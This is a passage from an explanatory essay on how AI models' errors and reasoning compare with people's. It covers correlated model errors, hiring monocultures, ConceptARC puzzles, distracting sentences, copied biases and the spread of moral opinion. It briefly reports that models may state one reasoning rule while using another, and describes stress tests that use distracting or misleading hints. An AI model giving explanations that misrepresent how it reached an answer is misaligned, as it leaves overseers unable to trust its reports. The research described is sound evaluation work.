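Later studies found similar overlap on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. Earlier research on different questions typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models judged which of two answers was better. Errors by models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as errors by two Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between errors by a leading model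 and a smaller open one.

This overlap makes a second machine opinion worth much less than it seems. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors when they estimate unknown quantities. If the errors in *n* estimates all have a correlation of *r* with one another, averaging the estimates reduces random error only as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.59, thirty estimates from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

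A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

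The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than that average would predict.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models. A well-written wrong option attracts anyone who half knows the subject. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's shared wrong answers with how often other models give the same wrong answer to the same question. The official answer can also be mistaken, as it was for the BoolQ question about shower gel. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question that all four models tested answered with D, although the official answer is B. The models may share a misconception,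 or they may all be right. But faulty questions probably can't explain the whole pattern, because the forecasting errors were measured against what later happened.

### Failing the same person repeatedly

Shared errors matter most when many institutions make decisions about the same people. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to three employers. If managers at each employer wrongly reject 10% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated, they make 300 wrongful rejections, but all three employers reject only about one person. If the employers instead use one algorithm that wrongly rejects 5%, wrongful rejections fall to 150, but all three employers reject the same 50 people.

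The algorithm makes half as many mistakes as the managers, but it shuts out about 50 times as many people. Measuring its accuracy at each employer separately would not reveal this. The example exaggerates the contrast, because managers share some prejudices, so their errors are not independent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected for one job after another. He later learned that the firms all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for signs of a mental health condition.

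*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied this using records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used one company, pymetrics, to screen applicants between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. An algorithm for each position then recommended some applicants, and employers typically rejected the rest.

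On average, the algorithms rejected 41.8% of applications. If each position had rejected people at that rate independently, about one in 6,000 applicants for ten positions would have been rejected for all ten, but 4% were. This rough calculation overstates the gap because some positions were more selective than others, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. They estimate that an applicant would need to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

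This is partly because some employers used the same algorithm, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other. Even where the algorithms differed, pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so playing badly once could hurt an applicant's chances with several employers.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. But the applicants were invented and had broadly similar qualifications, so employers had less reason to agree about them than about real applicants.

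The pymetrics data also cannot show that the rejections were mistakes, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. Some people are a poor fit for every job they apply for, but that does not fully explain the rejections. When the researchers ran every applicant through every algorithm, each person was recommended for at least one position.

Employers would not necessarily solve the problem by choosing different language models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random from 20, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but the overlap between models also limits an applicant's chance of being judged differently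 by another employer.

Having all employers use the same model also had benefits in the simulation. Successful applicants received more offers and got jobs they liked better, and people who could send many applications had less of an advantage. The number of vacancies doesn't fall when employers agree, so shared rankings change who gets the jobs more than how many people do. Whether shared errors are unjust therefore depends less on the total harm than on whether it's acceptable for the same people to bear it every time. For a loan or a job, where one acceptance is often enough, spreading mistakes across people seems much fairer.

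### When human-like errors are worth having

A machine and a person can have a high κ without thinking in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two methods of sorting a list can work completely differently and always produce the same result. Difficult cases can also raise κ. If 100 of 1,000 photographs are too dark for anyone to make out and the rest are easy, a person and a machine may both fail on those 100 and get nearly all the others right. Their κ would then be close to 1, even if they recognise objects in completely different ways. κ corrects for how accurate the two are, but not for how difficult each case is.

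Most comparisons between people and machines use pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise instantly. Legal advice and engineering decisions take longer and depend on training, and researchers seldom have several experts' answers to the same cases. The findings about vision are a reason to check for unfamiliar mistakes in those fields, but not a basis for predicting how many there will be.

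When a machine does make the same mistakes as people, this can be good or bad, depending on how the machine is used. Xu and colleagues argue that human-like failures are easier to predict and more acceptable. The argument is strongest where other people have to anticipate a mistake or catch it in time. Factories, hospitals and roads already have safeguards against the mistakes of tired or careless people, and these also help when a machine makes the same mistakes. But a machine that checks a doctor's work should not share the doctor's errors, because it would then approve the scans on which the doctor has missed a tumour. A machine that makes different errors is more useful there, provided that someone can tell whether the machine or the doctor is right when they disagree.

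κ also gives every error the same weight, although some do far more harm than others. BP would learn more from reading the questions its model missed than from a single score. If they were questions that engineers also miss, existing checks might cover them. If any engineer would have got them right, BP would have found the mistakes that its safeguards were least likely to catch. For the score itself, BP would need the engineers' answers to each question and a harder test. On an exam of 100 questions with both sides at 92%, one more shared error would move κ by about 0.14.

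## Does a machine that reaches the right answer reason as people do?

Neither accuracy nor error consistency can show how a machine reaches its answers, because two different procedures can give the same answer to every question in a test but different answers to other questions.

Suppose an engineer and a model each decide which of a plant's pumps to shut down. The engineer shuts down pumps with overheating bearings, and the model shuts down pumps that are more than ten years old. If all the old pumps in the test are overheating and none of the newer ones are, both score 100%. But the first time a newer pump overheats, the model will leave it running. A longer test would reveal the problem only if it included an old pump that wasn't overheating or a newer one that was, and its author may not think to include one.

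*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning from two other ways of answering a question correctly: recalling a memorised answer, and choosing the option whose words go best with those in the question. For example, one common-sense test asks where Sammy might go to find people, and a system can pick the right option, "populated areas", by association alone. The paper defines reasoning as a search in which each step depends on the result of the last, and that continues until it connects the question to an answer. The same question can require reasoning from one system and not from another. A model that has seen three school maths problems of some type may have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may only need to complete a familiar pattern.

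### The ConceptARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to test human-like abstract reasoning. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on one set of them, while people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues examined whether models that do well on such puzzles use the ideas the puzzles are about.

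They used 480 simpler puzzles from a related collection, ConceptARC. Each is about one of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside or above and below. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a grid before and after a change, then works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects.

The researchers tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each puzzle both as an image and as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 standing for each colour. The human results came from an earlier study, in which people recruited online solved the puzzles as images. Both the models and the people had to produce the grid and state their rule.

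Members of the team then compared each stated rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended. They called a rule "correct-intended" if the two matched, "correct-unintended" if it fitted all the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit them. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and one person's rule was to select the middle colour. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by their digits and take the second smallest. This rule fits every example and happens to give the right grid, but it ignores the colours' positions in the row.

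Sorting rules in this way takes judgement. When four graders independently sorted 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed 84.8% of the time on average (κ = 0.70). The table gives results for models that had a medium reasoning budget and could run code.

| | Right grids, text | Share of these without the intended rule | Right grids, images | Share of these without the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
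| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 28% | 5.8% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 39% |
| People | – | – | 73% | 7% |

With text inputs, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but it missed the intended idea behind about 27% of them, compared with 7% for people. The gap is probably real, but its size is unclear because the graders could not classify the rules behind 19% of people's correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. If those grids are excluded, it is 9%.

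The comparison is also uneven because people saw pictures while the models were given digits. Puzzles written in digits lend themselves to rules about digits, such as "overwrite the smaller number with the larger", and people might have used such rules too if they had seen the puzzles as text. Nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that earlier claims about human-like reasoning in machines were based on scores from this same text format, and their results undermine those claims.

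On images, by contrast, accuracy understated the models' competence. Their scores fell sharply, but they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid (40.0% against 29.2% for o3, and 23.5% against 5.8% for Gemini). They often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. The shares in the table's last column are rough for Gemini and Claude because each got only about 30 image grids right.

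These models are from 2025, but in a preliminary experiment the researchers also tested the later GPT-5.2 on the original ARC puzzles. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as ? or #, which leaves the puzzle unchanged. The model's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. Some of its success therefore depended on the digits, probably because it was trained on puzzles in that format.

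### A remark about cats

If a model solves a problem by reasoning about it, adding an irrelevant sentence should not change its answer. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for irrelevant sentences that change a model's answer. One AI model kept adding text to maths problems, DeepSeek V3 tried to solve them, and a third model checked the answers. With the added text, V3 failed on 574 of 1,618 problems it had previously solved. DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons step by step, failed on 114 of those 574.

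From these failures, the researchers picked three additions that could go with any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. They tried all three on 225 problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, counting a problem as failed if any of the three additions led to an error. For a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's answers, it rose to 8%, nearly three times the usual rate.

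The remark about cats had less effect than the paper's title suggests. It left R1's errors unchanged and raised the smaller model's by 24%, whereas the question about 175 doubled R1's errors and the savings advice multiplied them by 1.7. According to the paper's summary, the remark about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but these results don't support that.

Three additions also give a model three chances to fail. A model that erred at random 1.5% of the time, regardless of what was added, would fail at least once in three independent attempts about 4.4% of the time. The threefold increase is therefore meaningful only if the baseline allowed the same number of attempts.

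Rajeev and colleagues write that people ignore such sentences, but they ran no experiment with people. The question about 175 might well mislead people too, since psychologists have long known that an irrelevant number can pull people's estimates towards it. Some of the added text also changed the problems. When the researchers checked the altered problems that R1 had failed, only 60% still had their original meaning.

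The study's first version reports that OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini sometimes wrote answers more than one and a half times as long as usual, o1 in 26% of cases and o3-mini in 17%. It gives no error rates for either model. Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* describes wider tests on models including DeepSeek V3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4, in which errors rose by as much as 700%.

Newer leading models are much steadier. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise an answer as new information arrives. GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer after 0.9% of irrelevant updates, compared with up to 36% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant text changed the average scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by at most about 2 points, and by at most 0.6 points when the models reasoned before answering. However, a steady average can hide changes in individual answers.

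Smaller models still have the problem. In *DAGGER* (2026), Qwen 3-8B lost 14 to 20 points when maths problems included distracting details. Leading models can also still be misled by false text that looks relevant. For *Seirênes* (2026), researchers trained a model to write hints that start with a sound step and then introduce an error, and both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash followed the hints to wrong answers. A student might also follow such hints, so these mistakes are weaker evidence of non-human reasoning than a mistake caused by a remark about cats.

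### Biases copied from text

A machine can also behave as people do, but for a different reason. Many people are loss-averse, meaning they give a loss more weight than an equal gain. They may refuse a coin toss that would win them $6 or lose them $5, even though they would gain money on average. Language models sometimes refuse such bets too. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, argue that models copy such biases from text about people, even when the text describes them as biases. They ran four studies on GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024, running each model 100 separate times in each condition.

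In the first study, the models read that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth the same, but that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. (Other runs reversed the names.) The models then chose between a guaranteed sum in one of the currencies and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the guaranteed sum was 10, the models took it only if it came in the popular currency in 37.5% of the runs. When it was 5, half the value of the lottery, they still did so in 17%.

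In the second study, the models were told that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This is not evidence that people like Tenits, because anyone would rather have 12 coins than 11 of the same value. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. GPT-4o treated the choice as a preference for Tenits in every run.

The third study offered models coin tosses that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. Yechiam and Tarabeih used the models' choices to calculate a loss-aversion coefficient, λ, which is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. Someone who accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 has a λ between 6/5 and 6/4, and the researchers took the midpoint, 1.35. Before deciding, the models read about an invented experiment. When its participants were described as loss-averse, λ was about 1.24 for GPT-4o and 1.74 for Qwen. When they were described as inclined to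 gamble, λ was 1.07 for GPT-4o and 0.93 for Qwen. Changing the number of participants from 10,583 to 43 made almost no difference, although a small sample is much weaker evidence of how people behave.

The fourth study used real research. Without a paper to read, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09. After it read the summary of a review that put people's λ at 1.96, its λ rose to 1.79. With a review that found almost no loss aversion, its λ was 1.04. Qwen's λ moved in the same direction, but only between 1.05 and 1.17. A paper that describes a human bias can therefore produce the same bias in a model that reads it.

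This last study is the least convincing, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. A person given that instruction might also answer as the people in the paper did. The first two studies gave no such instruction, so they are better evidence of copying. But all four put the human behaviour in the prompt, so they suggest but don't show that models pick up biases in the same way during training. The copying is also easy to reduce. When GPT-4o decided on all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time, it copied people only where doing so had no downside.

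The cause of a model's bias matters to anyone who uses the model to predict human behavior. Suppose an insurer finds that a model is as loss-averse as its customers and uses the model to predict how they will react to a new policy. If the model's loss aversion depends on the text in its prompt, adding a research paper to the prompt will change the forecast even though the customers have not changed.

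### Ways to examine reasoning

Asking a system to explain its answer, as in the ConceptARC study, can reveal a rule that a score would not. But a system may state one rule and use another, so Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's grid followed from its stated rule. It did in more than 90% of the cases they examined. That makes the stated rules useful for predicting answers, although a model could still have reached an answer one way and described another way of reaching it. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rules fell into the same category all three times for only a little over half of the puzzles, so a single explanation is poor evidence that a model uses a consistent method.

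Altering a problem lets researchers test a machine's reasoning without trusting its explanation. If the change should make no difference, they don't need an answer key either, because they can check the answers for consistency. Researchers can also make a task longer to see when an ability fails. SciTechDaily reports on a test with colour words in mismatched colours, in which GPT-4o was 91% accurate with five words and 15% with forty. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 showed similar patterns.

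Altering a test can add a second task. Language models did well at letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" but worse when researchers rearranged the alphabet. One group concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the new version required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people have to count too, but that this may not hold them back because they can look at the new alphabet again.

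Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces the next piece of text. By writing down intermediate results and reading them back, it can keep computing for as long as the problem requires. On hard problems, the written steps can be part of the computation as well as a report on it. Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to judge whether the steps are valid, meaning that each follows from what came before, and faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer.

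A flawless proof can still misrepresent how a model reached its answer if the model already had the answer and wrote the proof to fit. Researchers can test for this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Some reasoning is also never written down. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that instead refines its internal state over many rounds. In one problem, a person has to buy larger jars because either the jars or the glow sticks were too big, and the model must say which. With only a few rounds it favoured the jars, but with more it switched to the glow sticks.

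The most direct way to study how a model reaches an answer is to look inside it. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that models gave much more weight to distracting text on problems they got wrong than on those they got right. This fits the idea that the distraction caused the errors, but doesn't prove it. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traced how irrelevant text lowers a model's internal score for the right answer. The effect appeared whether the text was about physics or a different fact about the same country.

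Internal analysis can also find an ability that a test misses. One small network had learned a general method for a kind of addition, but it still failed on new sums because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. However, researchers may read a human idea into an internal pattern that has little effect on what the network does. Outsiders also rarely have the access to leading commercial models that this analysis needs.

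### Do human tests measure anything in a machine?

BP's safety exam was written for engineers. An engineer who passes can probably also do things the exam doesn't cover, such as noticing that a gauge is stuck, because these abilities tend to go together in people. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should not assume they go together in machines.

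Their argument, first published in July 2025, comes from the theory of psychological testing. In its simplest form, a person's score on question *i* is

*X*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*T* + *e*ᵢ

Here *T* is the trait the test is meant to measure, *b*ᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on it, *a*ᵢ is a constant for that question and *e*ᵢ is random error. Test designers estimate *a* and *b* from the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. The test has measurement invariance between two groups if members with the same *T* give the same distribution of answers in both groups. If *b* is large for people but close to zero for a language model, the model will still receive a score, but we will learn almost nothing about the trait from it.

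A model can appear to have an ordinary human personality on a test even when its answers contradict each other. On one well-known test, people's average scores lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose a model answers "agree" to every question, which counts as 4. It scores 4 for being talkative but 2 for being quiet, because the test reverses the scale for that question. Its average is 3, which is within the human range.

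Sühr and colleagues want new tests based on how AI models differ from one another. They do not offer a finished test, and they acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on basic questions, such as whether a model counts as one individual or a whole population, or what a representative sample of models would be. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the ConceptARC study, discusses why AI does not reason like people and how to measure it better.

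The argument is a convincing warning against reading "intelligence" or "personality" into a score, but a weaker objection to testing machines on the work they will do. If BP wanted a model only to answer questions like those in the exam, 92% would be a reasonable estimate of its accuracy, whatever trait the exam measures in engineers. Sühr and colleagues themselves accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models.

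Millière and Rathkopf agree that a good score can mislead, but they think researchers too often overlook the opposite mistake, such as treating every failure as proof that an ability is missing. In one study, people beat language models at complicated grammar, but only the people had received instructions and practice. The models did as well as people or better when another researcher gave them a few examples. Similarly, in the ConceptARC study, Claude's score on text puzzles without tools rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers also accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

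Another form, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny that a machine has an ability because it does not work as people do. They instead ask whether its method is general and flexible. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums could not add, since it would fail on any sum outside the table, but a model with a general method could, even if no person has ever used that method.

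By that standard, a ConceptARC rule is not defective just because the puzzle's designers did not intend it. Beger and colleagues don't call such rules wrong, and they accept that non-human reasoning can be useful, for instance in finding new patterns in scientific data. But they also think people can understand and work with machines only if the machines grasp human abstractions.

### Is it fair to ask machines for better explanations?

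People cannot always explain their decisions accurately either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by naming a cause that seems plausible, not by observing what went on in their minds.

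This weakens the human side of the ConceptARC comparison a little, since people may also have stated rules that they didn't use. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Judges give reasons for their rulings, but they aren't asked to describe what happened in their brains. On their view, an algorithm should likewise give the kind of reasons people give one another, and need not expose its inner workings.

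In a 2022 reply, Günther and Kasirzadeh defended a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. They discuss driverless cars as an example. There are also practical reasons to hold machines to a higher standard. A bias in a widely used algorithm affects everyone it assesses, while a judge's hidden bias affects only that judge's cases. People also have a lifetime's experience of how other people go wrong, but that experience is a poor guide to a system that can fail because someone replaced a digit with a question mark.

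A machine is also easier to examine. Researchers can give a model the same case thousands of times, changing one detail each time, but a judge would remember the earlier versions. It seems fair to require such tests of machines, because they are easy to run and informative. Zerilli and colleagues are right, though, that it makes no sense to reject an accurate system for being opaque in favour of a person who is just as opaque and more often wrong.

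### When a different way of reasoning matters

A machine's reasoning is a reason to distrust its decisions mainly if it predicts failure on new cases. The ConceptARC results allow a rough check, because each rule had to fit the examples and then work on a new grid. The published percentages imply that o3 got the grid right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule for a text puzzle, and about 55% when it stated an unintended rule that also fitted the examples. The corresponding figures are 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude.

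Rules that explained the examples equally well differed greatly in how often they led to the right answer. Some of this difference may come from the difficulty of the puzzles, since a hard puzzle could make a model both miss the underlying idea and get the grid wrong. Even so, someone who read o3's rule before seeing its grid could have judged much better whether to trust the answer than someone who knew only that o3 was right about three quarters of the time.

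A method unlike human reasoning may do no harm when new cases are like those in the test. The bail algorithm did not reason like a judge, but it ranked defendants by risk more accurately than judges did, and making it reason more like a judge might have made it worse. A change in the law or in who gets arrested would be a good reason to test the algorithm again, as a change of symbols was for GPT-5.2.

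BP could apply the same test to its safety model. Engineers could grade the model's explanations for both its right and wrong answers, then change details in the questions, including some that should affect the answer and some that shouldn't. If the model still answers correctly after the kinds of changes a real plant would bring, BP has little reason to mind that it reaches its answers in its own way. Otherwise, the 92% score is little evidence of how good its advice would be outside the exam.

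## What is the standard when no decision is objectively right?

Many moral and social decisions can't be checked the way BP's safety exam or advice about a pump can. The exam questions have correct answers, and the advice turns out well or badly once someone follows it. But suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, a 30-year-old with no family and a 50-year-old with two children at home. Doctors will later learn how long the recipient lived, but not whether they chose the right patient, because that depends on how much the children should count against extra years of life.

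Some legal questions are similar. A court can establish that a shop left a spill on the floor for 20 minutes, but it must also decide whether 20 minutes was unreasonably long.

"Superhuman" has no clear meaning for these decisions. A machine can be shown to forecast better than every person, because later events reveal whose forecasts were accurate. But when moral decisions are scored only against people's opinions, a machine can do no better than agree with them, and it loses marks for disagreeing even if its judgement is better than theirs. Human judgement therefore becomes the reference again, and evaluators have to decide what counts as matching it.

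### The majority answer and the spread of answers

Suppose 100 people consider whether a parent may read a teenager's messages, and 60 say yes and 40 say no. One model answers yes every time, while another answers yes 60% of the time and no the rest.

| | Always says yes | Says yes 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority answer | 100% | 60% |
| Matches a person picked at random | 60% | 52% |
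| Gap between the model's share of yes answers and people's | 40 points | 0 |

Two people picked at random also agree 52% of the time, so the model that always says yes beats them, just as Ng's transcription machine beat people by always writing "um". But the model never gives its users the view that 40 people hold.

Which model is better depends on the job. A researcher who wants to simulate an opinion poll needs the model that reproduces the split. A hospital does not, because that model would give the same two patients different answers on different days, a fault that critics find in human judges. An adviser could avoid both problems by giving one recommendation and reporting that people are divided.

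Wu and Bodhwani (2026) survey 70 works in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* and separate three aims that researchers often mix up: covering the range of views people hold, answering faithfully from a stated point of view, and matching the share of people who hold each view. They also ask whose views count, because a model can match a whole population and misrepresent every group in it. In their example, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps these percentages correctly predicts that half of all people prefer A, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

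Models can often describe a split that their own answers don't reflect. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that when a model is asked how opinion divides, the shares it states are closer to the human shares than the probabilities behind its own answers, which concentrate on one or two options. Researchers can test the two abilities separately. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) does this by asking whether a statement is true and then whether most people would agree with it. A model that always says yes about the teenager's messages could still score well on the second question.

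### How well official answers reflect people's views

Most benchmarks for moral and social judgement have one official answer per item. Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine such benchmarks and had 117 people rate them, which produced 2,685 responses. Participants set a slider between 0 and 100 for each possible answer, then rated their confidence.

On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions, 72% on whether an act was morally permissible, and 73% on both irony and dark humour. On social support, where the task is to tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, agreement was 45%, below the 50% that guessing would give. For example, participants gave the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, although its official label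 is "unsupportive".

People can disagree with a label that matches the majority view, so 69.7% agreement does not mean that 30% of the labels are wrong. In the example of the teenager's messages, the label "yes" is the majority view, but only 60% of people agree with it. The result for social support is more serious because agreement fell below 50%, which is impossible on a two-way question if every label matches the majority of participants. Some of those labels must therefore contradict what most participants thought. A model that scored 100% on that benchmark would be less like these people than one that was marked wrong for giving the majority's answer to those questions.

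Ying and colleagues make five recommendations for testing whether a system is human-like. Two concern the choice of tasks, which should rest on a worked-out theory of the ability in question and be as rich and ambiguous as real situations. The other three concern the human data:

- Take the labels from a large enough sample of actual people.
- Keep the whole distribution of their answers and measure how far the model's distribution is from it, instead of reducing the answers to a majority vote.
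- Record how strongly each person holds a view and how sure they are, and compare the model with that too.

The last of these matters because the same average can come from different states of mind. A well-known photograph of a dress looks blue and black to some people and white and gold to others, and most are certain of what they see. An even split could also come from people who are all unsure. In the survey, many participants were highly confident in their middling ratings, so a middling rating was often a definite opinion that something was partly true.

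Ying and colleagues acknowledge that not every spread of answers is worth copying. People may disagree because a situation is ambiguous, or because the question is badly worded and they read it differently. A model that reproduced the second kind of disagreement would only be copying the benchmark's flaws.

### Where people disagree, models match them least

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgments with the spread of human opinion on 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the shares of answers that found the behaviour acceptable. The best single models were off by 25 percentage points on average. Models did well when nearly everyone agreed, but when people were almost evenly divided, the gap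 for GPT models grew to about 34 points. A model that always gave the same answer would be off by about 50 points on those divided dilemmas, so the GPT models varied their answers somewhat, but far too little.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. Part of the gap could come from the set-up, because people read the original posts while the models read shortened versions that another model had written to disguise the source. Forum users are also an unusual sample, but studies with very different designs have found the same pattern.

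One of these is the kidney study in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), which the team presented in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They gave models from 2024 and 2025 the same choices that people had faced in earlier experiments, each between two patients described by features such as age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The people had no specified medical training, according to the Penn State news release *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026).

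When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less reliably about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer of them. The models differed more from people when features conflicted. In a set of 28 comparisons, 289 people generally put age ahead of drinking, but would choose an older patient over a younger one who both drank heavily and had had cancer. Four models followed fixed rules instead: two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient whatever else was true, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

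The models also varied much less than people did. Over 14 pairs of patients, people chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while each model departed from its own usual choice in only 0.2% to 6.2% of its answers. But asking one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than like asking 60 people, and one person might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use a single system for all its cases, so patients would face that system's answers. That is a good reason to care about the result, but it doesn't make the model less human-like than an individual doctor.

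Their test of indecision avoids the problem because a single person can hesitate. When the researchers added a coin flip as an option, people chose it across most of the pairs, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference.

Training can make models choose a coin flip more often, but mostly not in the cases where people do. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58.0% of people's choices before training and 76.7% after, about as good as a simple decision tree trained only on those data. When flipping a coin was also an option, over 60% of the trained models' coin flips came in cases where people had made a choice, and the models made a choice in over 75% of the cases where people had flipped. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2026) reports that adding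 randomness inside a model as it answers moral dilemmas brings its choices closer to people's. The kidney results are a reason to check whether such a model is uncertain in the same cases as people, since a model that was uncertain at random could match people's overall rate.

### What would a reasonable person think?

The law often relies on ordinary judgement when it uses the word "reasonable". *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026), a Duke University study, put 25 questions about reasonable amounts to 500 people and 26 models from 2024 and 2025. The questions included how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and how long a building project may overrun. About half the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal one. Each model answered every question 20 times.

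Patel and colleagues conclude that the models generally track human judgement, though their statistical tests show that the match is far from exact. People's and models' answers differed in overall distribution on 23 of the 25 questions, in spread on 20, and in the tendency to be higher or lower on 19. With hundreds of answers to each question, however, such tests also detect small differences. The distributions were very far apart on only four questions.

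Models often turned a flexible standard into a fixed rule. Almost every model gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should provide, while people's answers varied. Where the models' typical answers differed from people's, they were often more generous to governments and companies.

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
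| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues write that no typical model answer was wildly different from the human one. That is hard to accept for detention, where the typical model answer was nine times as long. The models may have repeated the 90-day period that American law sets for removing people who have been ordered to leave, which could explain the difference. If so, their answers reflected the law more closely than the participants' answers did, but were a less useful guide to what ordinary people find reasonable.

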